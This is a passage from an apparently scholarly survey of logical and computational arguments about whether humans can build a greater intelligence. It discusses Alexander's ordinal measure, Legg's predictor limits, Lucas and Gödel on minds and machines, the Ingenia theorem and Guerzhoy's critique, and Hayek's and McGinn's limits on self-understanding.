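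He also drew a conclusion for readers who reject his measure of intelligence. A series of agents in which each totally endorses the next must end, because ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever. But the result puts no bound on the length of the series, and humans need only one step to build a greater intelligence. Any step down from $\omega$ leads to a finite number, which could be five or a billion, and a billion allows a billion more steps.

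In his 2020 paper, Alexander compared this result with the Knight-Darwin law in biology. Charles Darwin believed that no organism can fertilise itself for endless generations without an occasional cross with another individual. Similarly, a line of truthful machines cannot go on forever if each has a single designer who knows its code and knows that it is truthful, so an endless line must occasionally include a machine with at least two designers.

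Two parents can avoid this limit if each writes part of the child's code and hides it from the other. If the parents trust each other, both can trust the child, but neither knows its full code, so the theorem no longer requires the child to be less intelligent than its parents. But if a single ancestor designed both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child would have to be less intelligent than that ancestor.

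Choosing at random doesn't get a lone designer around this limit either. If the designer picks at random among several possible children and knows that the result will be truthful, it must know that every candidate is truthful, so it ranks above all of them. Ashby's random search helped because the designer didn't know in advance which results would be good, whereas this designer already knows that every candidate is truthful.

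Humans nearly always build complicated things together, but rarely in the way this escape requires. Engineers who can read one another's code are much like a single designer for the purposes of the theorem. If humans can get around the theorem, they probably do it some other way.

### What builders do not know

People who train a neural network can have its complete code, including every weight, but they don't know that everything it asserts is true. They know that some of it is false, because current systems make mistakes. The builders therefore do not totally endorse the network, so the theorem doesn't show which of them is more intelligent. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover such a network, since Alexander's agents know only truths. He admits there is little to say about badly behaved agents, such as one that announces out of spite that 1 equals 0.

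The theorem also wouldn't apply to a future network that never made a mistake, unless its builders could be certain that it never did. Alexander assumes too quickly that a designer who wants a network to make no mistakes would know that it makes none. An engineer can write a program without bugs and still be unable to prove that it has none.

Alexander says the logician Kurt Gödel anticipated his argument by remarking that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". But programmers don't necessarily know all the properties of the machines they program, as Turing's surprise at his own machines shows.

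The theorem implies that if people built only machines whose every mathematical belief they could certify as true, each machine would rank below its builders on Alexander's scale. The limit does not apply to builders who accept good evidence instead of certainty.

### Are ordinals a good measure?

It is also doubtful that ranking below someone on this scale means being less intelligent. Alexander defends his measure by comparing it to a ladder, which should have no top rung and which no mind should be able to climb completely. Computable ordinals meet both conditions, and he argues that climbing them takes pattern recognition, creativity and an ability to generalise. But he suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name than "intelligence", and he grants that a machine could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals.

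This is a bigger concession than it may seem, because his idealised agents lack most of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. They have unlimited time, so speed doesn't matter, and a simple chess program that a student could write in an afternoon would play perfectly. The agents also know everything that follows from what they know, so any agent that accepted the axioms of arithmetic would count as knowing theorems that took mathematicians centuries to prove. And since the agents sit in an empty room, the measure leaves out the ability to learn from new experience.

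Suppose a company lets its system announce only mathematical results that a proof checker accepts, and the staff know that the checker works and that its axioms are true. The staff then know the system's code and know that its announcements are true, so they outrank it on Alexander's scale. Yet the system might find proofs in a day that none of them would have found in a lifetime, and most people would then call it the better mathematician.

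Alexander accepts that his theorem allows a child machine to be faster than its parent and better at solving problems, possibly so much faster that the parent could never simulate it. He compares a line of such machines to a mathematical game in which a hydra seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies in the end. Each generation might look more capable while its knowledge of ordinals shrank. These machines could still be more intelligent than their parents in the ordinary sense.

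An agent can also score highly on this measure by taking someone else's word for a result. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts that $\epsilon_0$ is an ordinal because a trusted mathematics professor said so. That agent would outrank a self-taught genius who had reached only $\omega^2$, even though it did none of the creative work itself.

### Programs that nobody can prove are good

A separate result concerns whether people could ever identify a very intelligent program by mathematics alone. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked how general a prediction method could be. The predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones, produced by some program, and guesses each next digit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gave his predictors unlimited computing time and data, so any limit he found would be a logical one.

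No predictor can learn every such sequence. For any predictor, one can write a program that computes the predictor's next guess and prints the opposite. Consider a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. It gets every digit of the simple pattern 10101010… wrong. Adding randomness to the guesses doesn't help much, because the program can always print whichever digit the predictor is less likely to guess.

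Legg measured the complexity of a predictor or a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For any predictor, a program barely longer than the predictor can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of at least about $n$.

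He also showed that such predictors exist. A predictor can run every program of length up to $n$ side by side and predict with one that matches the digits seen so far. But some programs stop or get stuck, and the predictor could wait for them forever. Legg solved this by building in the number of programs that keep printing indefinitely, so the predictor waits for only that many. No algorithm can calculate this number for every $n$. If one could, the predictor would need only that algorithm and $n$, which would make it far simpler than Legg had proved it could be.

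His strongest result is about proof. Take any consistent formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules that never leads to a contradiction. If it can express statements about predictors, then beyond some level of complexity it cannot prove of any predictor that it is powerful enough to reach that level. The argument goes as follows:

1. Choose a large level, such as $n = 1{,}000{,}000$.
2. Write a search program that goes through every possible proof in order. When it finds a proof that some predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity $n$, it prints that predictor and stops.
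3. The search program is short. It contains the axioms, some instructions and the number $n$, which takes only about 20 bits to write down.
4. If the search succeeded, this short program would be a way of producing the predictor, so the predictor would have low complexity.
5. But a predictor that powerful must have a complexity of about a million bits. The search can therefore never succeed, and no such proof exists.

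Legg estimated that, for reasonable choices of formal system, the barrier would be at a complexity of roughly 1,000. In bits, that is about as much text as one long sentence, so nearly all useful software is more complex than that.

Legg concluded that people cannot use mathematics to discover extremely powerful predictors. That is true if discovering one means proving that it is powerful, but people can find a program without proving anything about it. A list of all programs in order of length contains every powerful predictor, so someone could copy one out by accident. A search like Ashby's, or training a neural network, can find good programs by testing them. Such a search could be intractable without being logically impossible. Legg expected the development of very general predictors to become "mainly an experimental endeavour", which fairly describes how developers have built neural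 networks since.

His standard is also much higher than a greater intelligence would need to meet. It requires a predictor to stop making mistakes on every sequence up to the chosen complexity, including sequences that take an extremely long time to produce. Legg proved that one fixed, simple predictor can learn all the sequences whose $n$th digit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. For the hundredth digit, that allows more than $10^{30}$ steps. Nobody could therefore compute in practice the sequences that require complex predictors, and humans cannot predict them either. The simple predictor takes far too long to run to be useful, but it shows that the logical barrier concerns very strange sequences.

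Rice's theorem also does not necessarily make it impossible to tell whether a machine is intelligent. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have it or none do. Fox (2024) found in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem does not in general apply to traits of machines, such as being intelligent or moral. Even where no general method exists, builders may be able to judge the particular machine in front of them, just as anyone can see that Alexander's program `End` stops, although no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop.

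### Lucas's argument

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that logic ruled out even a machine that could do everything a human mind can. He relied on two theorems that Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems strong enough for simple arithmetic. Gödel showed that if such a system is consistent, there are true statements it cannot prove. For each system, he constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in this system". A consistent system cannot prove that sentence, so the sentence is true. He also showed that no such system can prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

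Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that any machine that proves arithmetical statements works like a formal system, so there is a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. A person can do something the machine cannot, which is to follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. If engineers add the sentence to the machine, they create a different machine with its own Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. The same is true if they program the machine to keep adding such sentences automatically.

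Turing had objected that a person could beat only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas replied that he was asking only whether minds and machines were the same, not whether minds were superior. He argued that even a trivial question would show that they differ if a mind could answer it and a machine could not.

Even if Lucas was right, humans might still be able to build a greater intelligence. He expected machines to outdo human minds at particular tasks and allowed that a machine might be better in nearly all respects. A machine that beat the best humans at everything except recognising its own Gödel sentence would count as a greater intelligence.

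The usual reply to Lucas comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Salmon (2001), in *The Limits of Human Mathematics*, grants that people may know this about some fairly simple systems. But a system that captured everything humans can prove would be much more complex, and its consistency might be far from obvious. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, adds that no general procedure can tell consistent machines from inconsistent ones.

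Judging whether a system is consistent can be as hard as solving a famous mathematical problem. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) imagines adding the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to the standard axioms of arithmetic. The new system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and when Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was. Lucas's argument requires that humans be able to settle every question of this kind.

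Lucas saw this difficulty in his original paper, where he wrote that the most anyone could say was that the machine is consistent, "provided we are". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he later argued that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. He also argued that perhaps nobody can think without assuming their own consistency. But people may hold contradictory beliefs without noticing, and they could be inconsistent even if they have to assume they aren't.

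Other critics attacked different steps in Lucas's argument. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a formal system equal to the human mind might be so complicated that no human could construct its Gödel sentence. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can consistently assert it and Lucas cannot, but hardly anyone would conclude that his mind is fundamentally different in kind. According to Cheng, most philosophers and logicians find arguments like Lucas's unconvincing, although they agree less about where the mistake is.

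### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. He allowed that both might be true.

Suppose some machine could prove exactly the statements that humans could prove with unlimited time and no mistakes. All of those statements are true, so the machine is consistent. Its consistency is then a mathematical truth that the machine cannot prove. Since humans can prove only what the machine can, they cannot prove it either. So if such a machine existed, some mathematical truths would be permanently beyond human proof.

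Some philosophers have questioned this argument, including George Boolos, who thought it too unclear what it would mean for the human mind to be equivalent to a machine. Salmon thinks the argument can be made secure. According to *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020), most scholars who write about the disjunction accept it, but nobody has found compelling evidence for or against either half. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but did not think he could prove it.

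The disjunction leaves open the possibility of building a machine equal to human mathematical intuition. Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that his theorems did not rule out such a "theorem-proving computer", although he thought one highly unlikely for other reasons. If it existed, people could not know both its exact specification and that it worked correctly. Those are the two conditions that make up total endorsement, and here too the problem arises only when both hold.

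Later logicians made the point precise using a formal theory, described by Koellner, that includes arithmetic, truth and what an ideal human mind could prove. Reinhardt showed that the theory is consistent with the ideal mind being a machine, and Timothy Carlson showed that the mind could even know that it was one. But it could never know which machine it was. Koellner concludes that arguments like Lucas's cannot succeed without stronger assumptions than their defenders have stated.

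In a footnote to the 1951 lecture, which Salmon quotes, Gödel added that people might completely understand how such a mechanism worked physically but could not see that it must always give correct results. He wrote that they could still become confident in it by checking enough of its results.

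## Is making a human-level mind too hard to compute?

Gödel suggested that a builder could judge machines by their results, but the builder would still have to find a machine worth judging. That search may be logically possible even if it would take longer than the age of the universe. In 2024, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published what they called a proof that making a human-like mind by machine learning is a search of this kind.

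### How a solvable problem becomes hopeless

Suppose a couple are choosing wedding guests under conditions such as "invite Ann or Bob" and "leave out Bob or Carol, or invite Dan". This is an example of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no choices meets every condition. Checking one guest list takes moments, but finding a list that meets every condition may mean trying a great many. With $n$ possible guests there are $2^n$ lists, so each extra guest doubles the number.

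The table compares trying every list with a method that needs only $n^3$ steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second:

| Possible guests | Trying all $2^n$ lists | A method with $n^3$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 second | 0.00003 seconds |
| 60 | about 37 years | 0.0002 seconds |
| 100 | about 40 trillion years | 0.001 seconds |

A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more guests in the same time, because each added guest doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

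Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^3$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve this quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution this quickly. As of December 2026, no one had proved whether the two classes are the same, though most specialists expect that they differ.

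A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-hard. Researchers usually prove that a new problem is NP-hard by reduction, which means showing how a fast method for it would also solve a known NP-hard problem. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), early results of this kind helped establish NP-hardness as a sufficient reason to regard a problem as intractable. That reasoning assumes that P and NP differ, since otherwise satisfiability would have a fast method.

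NP-hardness is also about the worst cases, and many actual cases are much easier. If every condition mentions at most two guests, the wedding puzzle is easy to solve even with thousands of guests. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points from the layout of a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

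*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The paper assumes that human thinking is a form of computation, so at least one suitable program exists. It also assumes that this program runs fast, so any difficulty must lie in finding it.

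They call the task AI-by-Learning. Situations and behaviours are strings of zeros and ones, with $n$ as the maximum length of a situation, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the examples come. The engineer receives a way of drawing examples from $\mathcal{D}$ and a size limit, $K$. The engineer has to find a program $A$, no longer than $K$, that does better than guessing. With probability at least $\delta(n)$, the search must end in a program for which

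$$p_A - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \;\ge\; \epsilon(n)$$

Here $p_A$ is the chance that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. The set $B$ contains all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that are human-like in situation $s$, so the fraction is the chance that a blind guess would be human-like. If 5 of 1,000 possible behaviours were human-like in each situation, guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time.

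The program only has to beat guessing by $\epsilon(n)$, and the engineer only has to find such a program with probability $\delta(n)$. Both can be tiny as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning that for some fixed $d$ they stay above $1/n^d$ once $n$ is large. With $d=2$ and situations 1,000 digits long, a one-in-a-million advantage over guessing would be enough.

### The reduction

The authors' proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that pair a string of $n$ digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. The solver also knows that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of length at most $k$ always predicts the single digit correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. "Noticeably" has an exact meaning here, since the best edge over the coin is at most

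$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-c}}}$$

for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1. With $n=1{,}000$ and $c=0.1$, that is about one in $10^{151}$.

Telling perfection from chance sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. It is therefore intractable if NP contains problems that no fast method can solve, even with the help of random choices. Nobody has proved that this is so, though most specialists believe it. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows:

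1. Suppose the engineer had a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat its strings as situations and its single digits as behaviours, and set $K=k$.
3. Run the engineer's method on the puzzle several times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
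5. This whole procedure is fast, so it would be a fast method for an intractable problem. The engineer's method therefore cannot exist.

The tests work because a non-negligible edge is large enough to detect. For example, tens of thousands of fresh examples are enough to distinguish 51% accuracy from 50%. The size limit also matters because a longer program might predict the digits well even when no program of length $k$ could.

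### What the authors concluded

Van Rooij and colleagues named this result the Ingenia theorem. They concluded that engineers might succeed in trivially simple situations, but that reaching human-level complexity would take astronomical amounts of time and data. They therefore rejected as false the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, and said any system built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy".

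They knew this would sound strange to anyone who had used a recent AI system. They answered that such systems seem human-like only in lenient tests and would be wrong in exponentially many situations. They also ruled out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly make the pieces and quickly join them, they would have a fast method for making the whole mind, which is impossible according to the theorem.

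Van Rooij and Guest, who co-wrote the paper, have since restated its conclusion just as firmly. Their *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the sun would die out before anyone created human-level AI through machine learning. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij said that even with astronomical resources, such systems "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition. But in a footnote to a draft of the 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest allowed that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks".

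That concession is hard to reconcile with how little the theorem requires of a system. Suppose guessing gives a human-like response half the time. A system that guesses in 99% of situations, and gives a human-like response 60% of the time in the other 1%, scores 50.1% overall. A fixed advantage of 0.1 percentage points is non-negligible, so a system that mimics people even slightly better than guessing in a fixed share of situations passes the test that the theorem supposedly shows to be infeasible. The authors could reply that this share shrinks towards zero as situations become more complex, but they haven't shown that it does.

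### Sorting pictures by brightness

The more basic problem is in the second step of the proof. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that the engineer's method has to work only on human behaviour. The proof applies it to Perfect-vs-Chance puzzles, whose digits may not resemble human behaviour at all. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on those puzzles, and then there would be no contradiction. The switch is easy to miss because $\mathcal{D}$ stands for human behaviour in the description of the task, but for any distribution that a fast program can sample from in the proof. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published the objection in 2026.

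Guerzhoy tested the proof by applying it to other tasks. Suppose a computer has to learn from examples to separate dark pictures from bright ones. Each point in a picture has a brightness from 0 to 255, and a picture counts as dark if its average is below 128. A short program can learn this task by calculating the average brightness of each picture and finding the cut-off that best separates the examples. But if pictures replace the situations and the labels "dark" and "bright" replace the behaviours, the same proof seems to show that the task is intractable.

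He also used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that, in 2012, a neural network learned to classify well. The brightness example is more decisive because nobody could argue that the program only appears to succeed.

The paper does prove that, under the usual assumptions, no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program can produce. Computer scientists had known similar results since the 1980s. Cryptographic hash functions, for example, are quick to compute but scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to predict their output from examples. Human behaviour would have to be similarly patternless for the theorem to apply, but it clearly has a lot of structure. Chess players almost always make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences.

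Van Rooij and colleagues argued that their idealised engineer has an easier job than real engineers do, so the real task must be at least as hard. Perfect data does make the idealised job easier, but having to cope with every possible pattern makes it harder. An engineer who cannot cope with every possible pattern may still be able to cope with the particular ones needed to build a human-level mind.

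The authors' closest answer is that their distributions are not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to produce the samples. Guerzhoy replied that this condition still allows strings of gibberish that people would hardly ever write. In their 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest repeated the theorem's conclusion without discussing his objection.

### Inductive bias

Structure helps because no learner can predict new cases from examples alone. Suppose a hidden rule gives a yes or a no for each of eight situations, and a learner has seen seven of the answers. Two rules fit those answers, and they disagree about the eighth. If every rule is equally likely, no method can predict the eighth answer better than guessing.

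In practice some rules are much more likely than others, and a learner that favours the likely ones does better. This built-in preference is called an inductive bias. The network that learned ImageNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in a picture, so what it learns about ears in one corner also applies in the others. This bias suits photographs, because objects can appear anywhere in them, but it would be little help if someone had shuffled the pixels of every picture.

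The same learner can thus succeed on one kind of data and fail on another, which is why we can infer little about any particular distribution from a theorem about all of them. Children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, so at least one kind of learner has a suitable bias for human behaviour. Engineers don't know how to specify that bias, but a different one may also work.

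### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy does not think the flaw is easy to fix. A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to deal with the possibility that some learning method has an inductive bias that suits human behaviour especially well, even if a blind search would take far too long.

Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow complicated algorithms, such as a cryptographic hash function, with pen and paper. A learner that saw only the inputs and outputs would have little hope of predicting the results. But the task might become much easier if the examples included the person's working, and might be unnatural without it.

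Guerzhoy's extreme example is the one-time pad, a code that combines each message with a secret random key. Without the key, neither a learning algorithm nor a human could predict the coded message, so a machine's failure to do so wouldn't show that it was less intelligent than people. Anyone who repaired the proof in this way would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour was worth learning.

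None of this proves that engineers can succeed. Nobody has shown that human behaviour has the right structure for a machine to learn it in a reasonable time, and Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a good enough inductive bias. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof human-level AI is inevitable. His objection removes their reason for thinking the task infeasible, which leaves the question open.

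Even a repaired theorem would apply only to builders who had nothing but samples of human behaviour to work from. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from the rules, without any human games. Similarly, a program that checks mathematical proofs can reward a learner for results that no human has produced. AI-by-Learning leaves out these sources of information, which may be especially useful for building a greater intelligence rather than an imitation of humans.

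### The existence of human minds

Human minds exist, so some physical process must have been able to make them. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that anyone who thinks producing beings with human-level language is intractable if P and NP differ must accept either that P equals NP or that people exist only because of an exponentially unlikely event. Guerzhoy thinks doubting that P and NP differ would be more reasonable than believing in such an event.

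*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online essay, argues that there is a significant probability that designing a general intelligence from scratch is intractable, and that evolution managed it only for "anthropic reasons". Intelligent life might arise on almost no planets, but anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve must live on one where it did. People would therefore find themselves here whether evolution's task had been easy or nearly impossible, so their existence alone is weak evidence that it was easy and no evidence that it was hard. The essay adds that the timing of human evolution seems consistent with its view, but this is modest support because the same timing could also fit other views.

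The dilemma also leaves out a third possibility, that evolution solved one case of a fixed size through an enormous amount of search, or solved a case that was never among the hard ones. Intractability describes how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger, and NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so neither explanation would require extraordinary luck or a surprising answer to P versus NP. Human engineers might face an easy case too, but they could not carry out as much search as evolution did.

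### McDermott's argument

The American computer scientist Drew McDermott used P versus NP differently in his 2012 reply to Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that an intelligence explosion would follow if people made AI by an extendible method, one that is easy to improve. McDermott replied that no such method exists if P differs from NP.

His conclusion depends on how he defined the term. He required each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, all the solvable problems up to a certain size from an NP-complete class. The size limit had to rise with each round of improvement. NP-complete problems are NP-hard, so a method that could keep this up would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which is impossible if P and NP differ.

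Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon answered McDermott the same year in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They agreed that P and NP probably differ but said that his definition was far too strict. An intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense requires only that programs improve until they vastly outperform humans, not that they solve every case of an NP-hard problem.

This answer is even stronger for the first step, from human minds to greater ones. Suppose the best human planner finds delivery routes that are 10% longer than the shortest possible, and a machine finds routes that are only 2% longer than the shortest. The machine is the better planner, even though neither finds the shortest routes.

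*10 quick takes about AGI*, another online essay, claims more broadly that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on what AI or humans can do, because the theory's results are mainly about fully general solutions and how they behave as problems grow without limit. That claim is too strong, because if P and NP differ, no machine will ever have a method that quickly solves every large satisfiability puzzle, and some of those puzzles may matter in practice. But humans have no such method either, so a machine could lack one and still outperform the best humans.

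## Can a mind understand itself well enough to design another?

If Good was right that designing an ultraintelligent machine takes a better understanding of human minds, people would have to understand a mind at least as complex as their own before they could design a more intelligent one. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no mind can fully understand one as complex as itself. Other writers have suggested that some minds could, but that human minds happen not to be among them.

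### Hayek's argument

Hayek, who later won a Nobel prize for his economics, published a book about the brain in 1952, *The Sensory Order*. He described the brain as a network of nerve fibres that sorts incoming signals. Two events look or feel the same to a person if they set off the same further activity in the network. Hayek thought that explaining something was a more elaborate kind of sorting. Lewis (2017), in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, follows the argument he built on this idea from a 1943 essay to the last pages of the book. It runs roughly as follows:

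1. To explain a thing is to classify it or to build a model of it.
2. Anything that classifies must have a more complex structure than the things it classifies.
3. A mind can therefore fully explain only things that are less complex than itself.
4. No mind is less complex than itself.
5. So no mind can fully explain itself.

The same reasoning would rule out a full explanation of any other mind of equal or greater complexity. Hayek was writing about the study of human action, though, not the design of minds. He wanted to show that it could not replace all talk of beliefs and purposes with descriptions of physical events, as some psychologists and philosophers of his day hoped to do. He called the idea of a mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction" and, according to the blog post *but our brain can’t understand the picture*, saw it as a general case of Gödel's theorem.

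The second step is the doubtful one, because a classifier can be simpler than the things it classifies. A weighbridge sorts lorries into legal and overweight ones, and it is much simpler than a lorry. Nor does a machine have to be complex to handle many combinations of features. If it sorts parcels by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a parcel is heavy or fragile, it has to be ready for all 1,024 combinations, while each parcel has only one. Yet a short program can print a ten-digit label for any parcel. At most, the second step is true of a classifier that captures every detail of its object.

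A system can sometimes contain a complete description of itself. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine carries one, and a computer program can print its own code. A computer cannot, in general, keep a full record of everything in its own memory, because the record would fill the memory and leave no room for the program that keeps it. But a designer needs to know how a mind works, which doesn't require a record of what every nerve cell is doing at the moment.

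People can also store a description outside their heads. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. At four bytes per connection, a list of them would take up 400 terabytes, which would fit on about twenty large hard drives. Nobody knows how to measure all those connections in a living person, and the list alone would not be enough to understand how the brain works. Still, the brain's size is no reason to think people could never have a description of it.

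### Understanding a processor

A modern processor contains tens of billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches. No engineer can keep them all in mind, but engineers can understand a processor by thinking about one level at a time. Four transistors make a gate that outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Nine of these gates can form an adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit. A chain of sixty-four adders can add two 64-digit binary numbers. The chain contains 2,304 transistors, but an engineer who understands the gate, the adder and the chain understands all of it. The designer of the next level up only needs to know that the chain adds numbers.

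Nobody can model every detail at once, but someone may still be able to explain the whole. *The Sensory Order* has a section on what Hayek called "explanation of the principle", which *Beyond Complexity* (2011) describes as the kind of explanation that remains possible for complex things. In a passage quoted in *From The Sensory Order to the Liberal Order* (Horwitz, 2000), he allowed that people may know the principle on which the mind works without knowing all the particular facts behind an act. Similarly, Darwin's theory explains how new species arise but doesn't let anyone predict which species will exist in a million years.

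*Hayek and the Machines* (Caton, 2025) compares Hayek's limit with Turing's proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop. The comparison fits this narrower reading of Hayek well, since Turing could write programs without always being able to predict what they would do.

In a later essay, *Hayek on Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek also argued that people who set up the right conditions can produce something far more complex than they could assemble piece by piece, although they control only the general character of the result. A gardener does this with an apple tree, and developers do something similar when they train a neural network.

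One weakness of the processor example is that engineers arranged processors in levels partly so that people could understand them. The brain evolved without that constraint, so one group of nerve cells may do several jobs at once, and its behaviour may depend on details elsewhere in the brain. The example still shows that Hayek's reasoning doesn't rule out an explanation of the brain, but the principles could be too complicated for people to find.

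### Are human brains too weak?

The American physicist Emerson Pugh is credited with a shorter version of the worry, that if the human brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to a 1977 book by Pugh's son, who remembered hearing it from his father in about 1938.

Pugh's saying assumes that a brain always becomes harder to understand at least as fast as it becomes better at understanding. There is no obvious reason it should. If a brain grew by adding copies of a circuit it already had, it might become much more capable while its basic design stayed the same. Much of the brain also handles functions such as balance, breathing and vision, so a brain could be good at explaining things without being complicated in every other way.

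Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, suggested more cautiously in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that it might simply be an accident that human brains are too weak to understand themselves. A giraffe's brain works on much the same principles as a human one, but a giraffe has no hope of working those principles out. Humans might be above the level of intelligence needed, or just below it, in which case somewhat cleverer beings might find the human brain perfectly clear.

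Hofstadter's version is much harder to dismiss than Pugh's because it doesn't depend on a law that applies to all minds. It is a special case of Chalmers's failure of takeoff. But tools are most likely to make up for a shortfall in ability when it is small. For example, most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but nearly all of them can do it with a pencil.

### Problems and mysteries

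In the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. A dog will never understand prime numbers, and Chomsky considers it a truism that human minds have similar limits, since they are biological organs too. The psychologist Steven Pinker added the evolutionary reason that natural selection would not have favored brainpower that did not help people survive and have children. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought any finite mind, evolved or not, would have such limits, because its structure must restrict the thoughts it can have.

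Chomsky's suggested example of a mystery was what causes a person to do one thing and not another. The British philosopher Colin McGinn chose consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he argued that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces conscious experience, and that humans will never grasp what that property is.

Colin McGinn called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to a grasp of that property. As an example, he imagined a mind that could form ideas only by copying what it had perceived. It could never think of atoms, so it could never explain why ice melts, though it might still notice that ice melts and wonder why. He argued that a mind can recognise a problem without being able to form the idea that would solve it. Similarly, a species might imagine a greater intelligence and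 be unable to make one.

McGinn thought there were only two places to look for the missing property, and that neither would work:

- People can look inward, but introspection shows them their experiences without showing how the brain produces them. They also seem able to form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have. A complete theory would have to explain what echolocation is like for a bat, and McGinn doubted that any human could grasp that.
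- People can study the brain, but their senses show them only more physical structure. To explain that structure, scientists need only further physical properties, so nothing leads them to the one that accounts for consciousness.

He later explained the difficulty more broadly. He thought that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, and that consciousness could not be understood this way. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, Fodor summed up the position as saying that people either aren't smart enough for the problem or are "smart in the wrong way".

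### Would a builder need to solve the mystery?

Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, a system might outperform people at intellectual tasks without being conscious. If only conscious systems could do so, builders would have to produce consciousness but wouldn't have to explain it, just as parents have conscious children without explaining consciousness.

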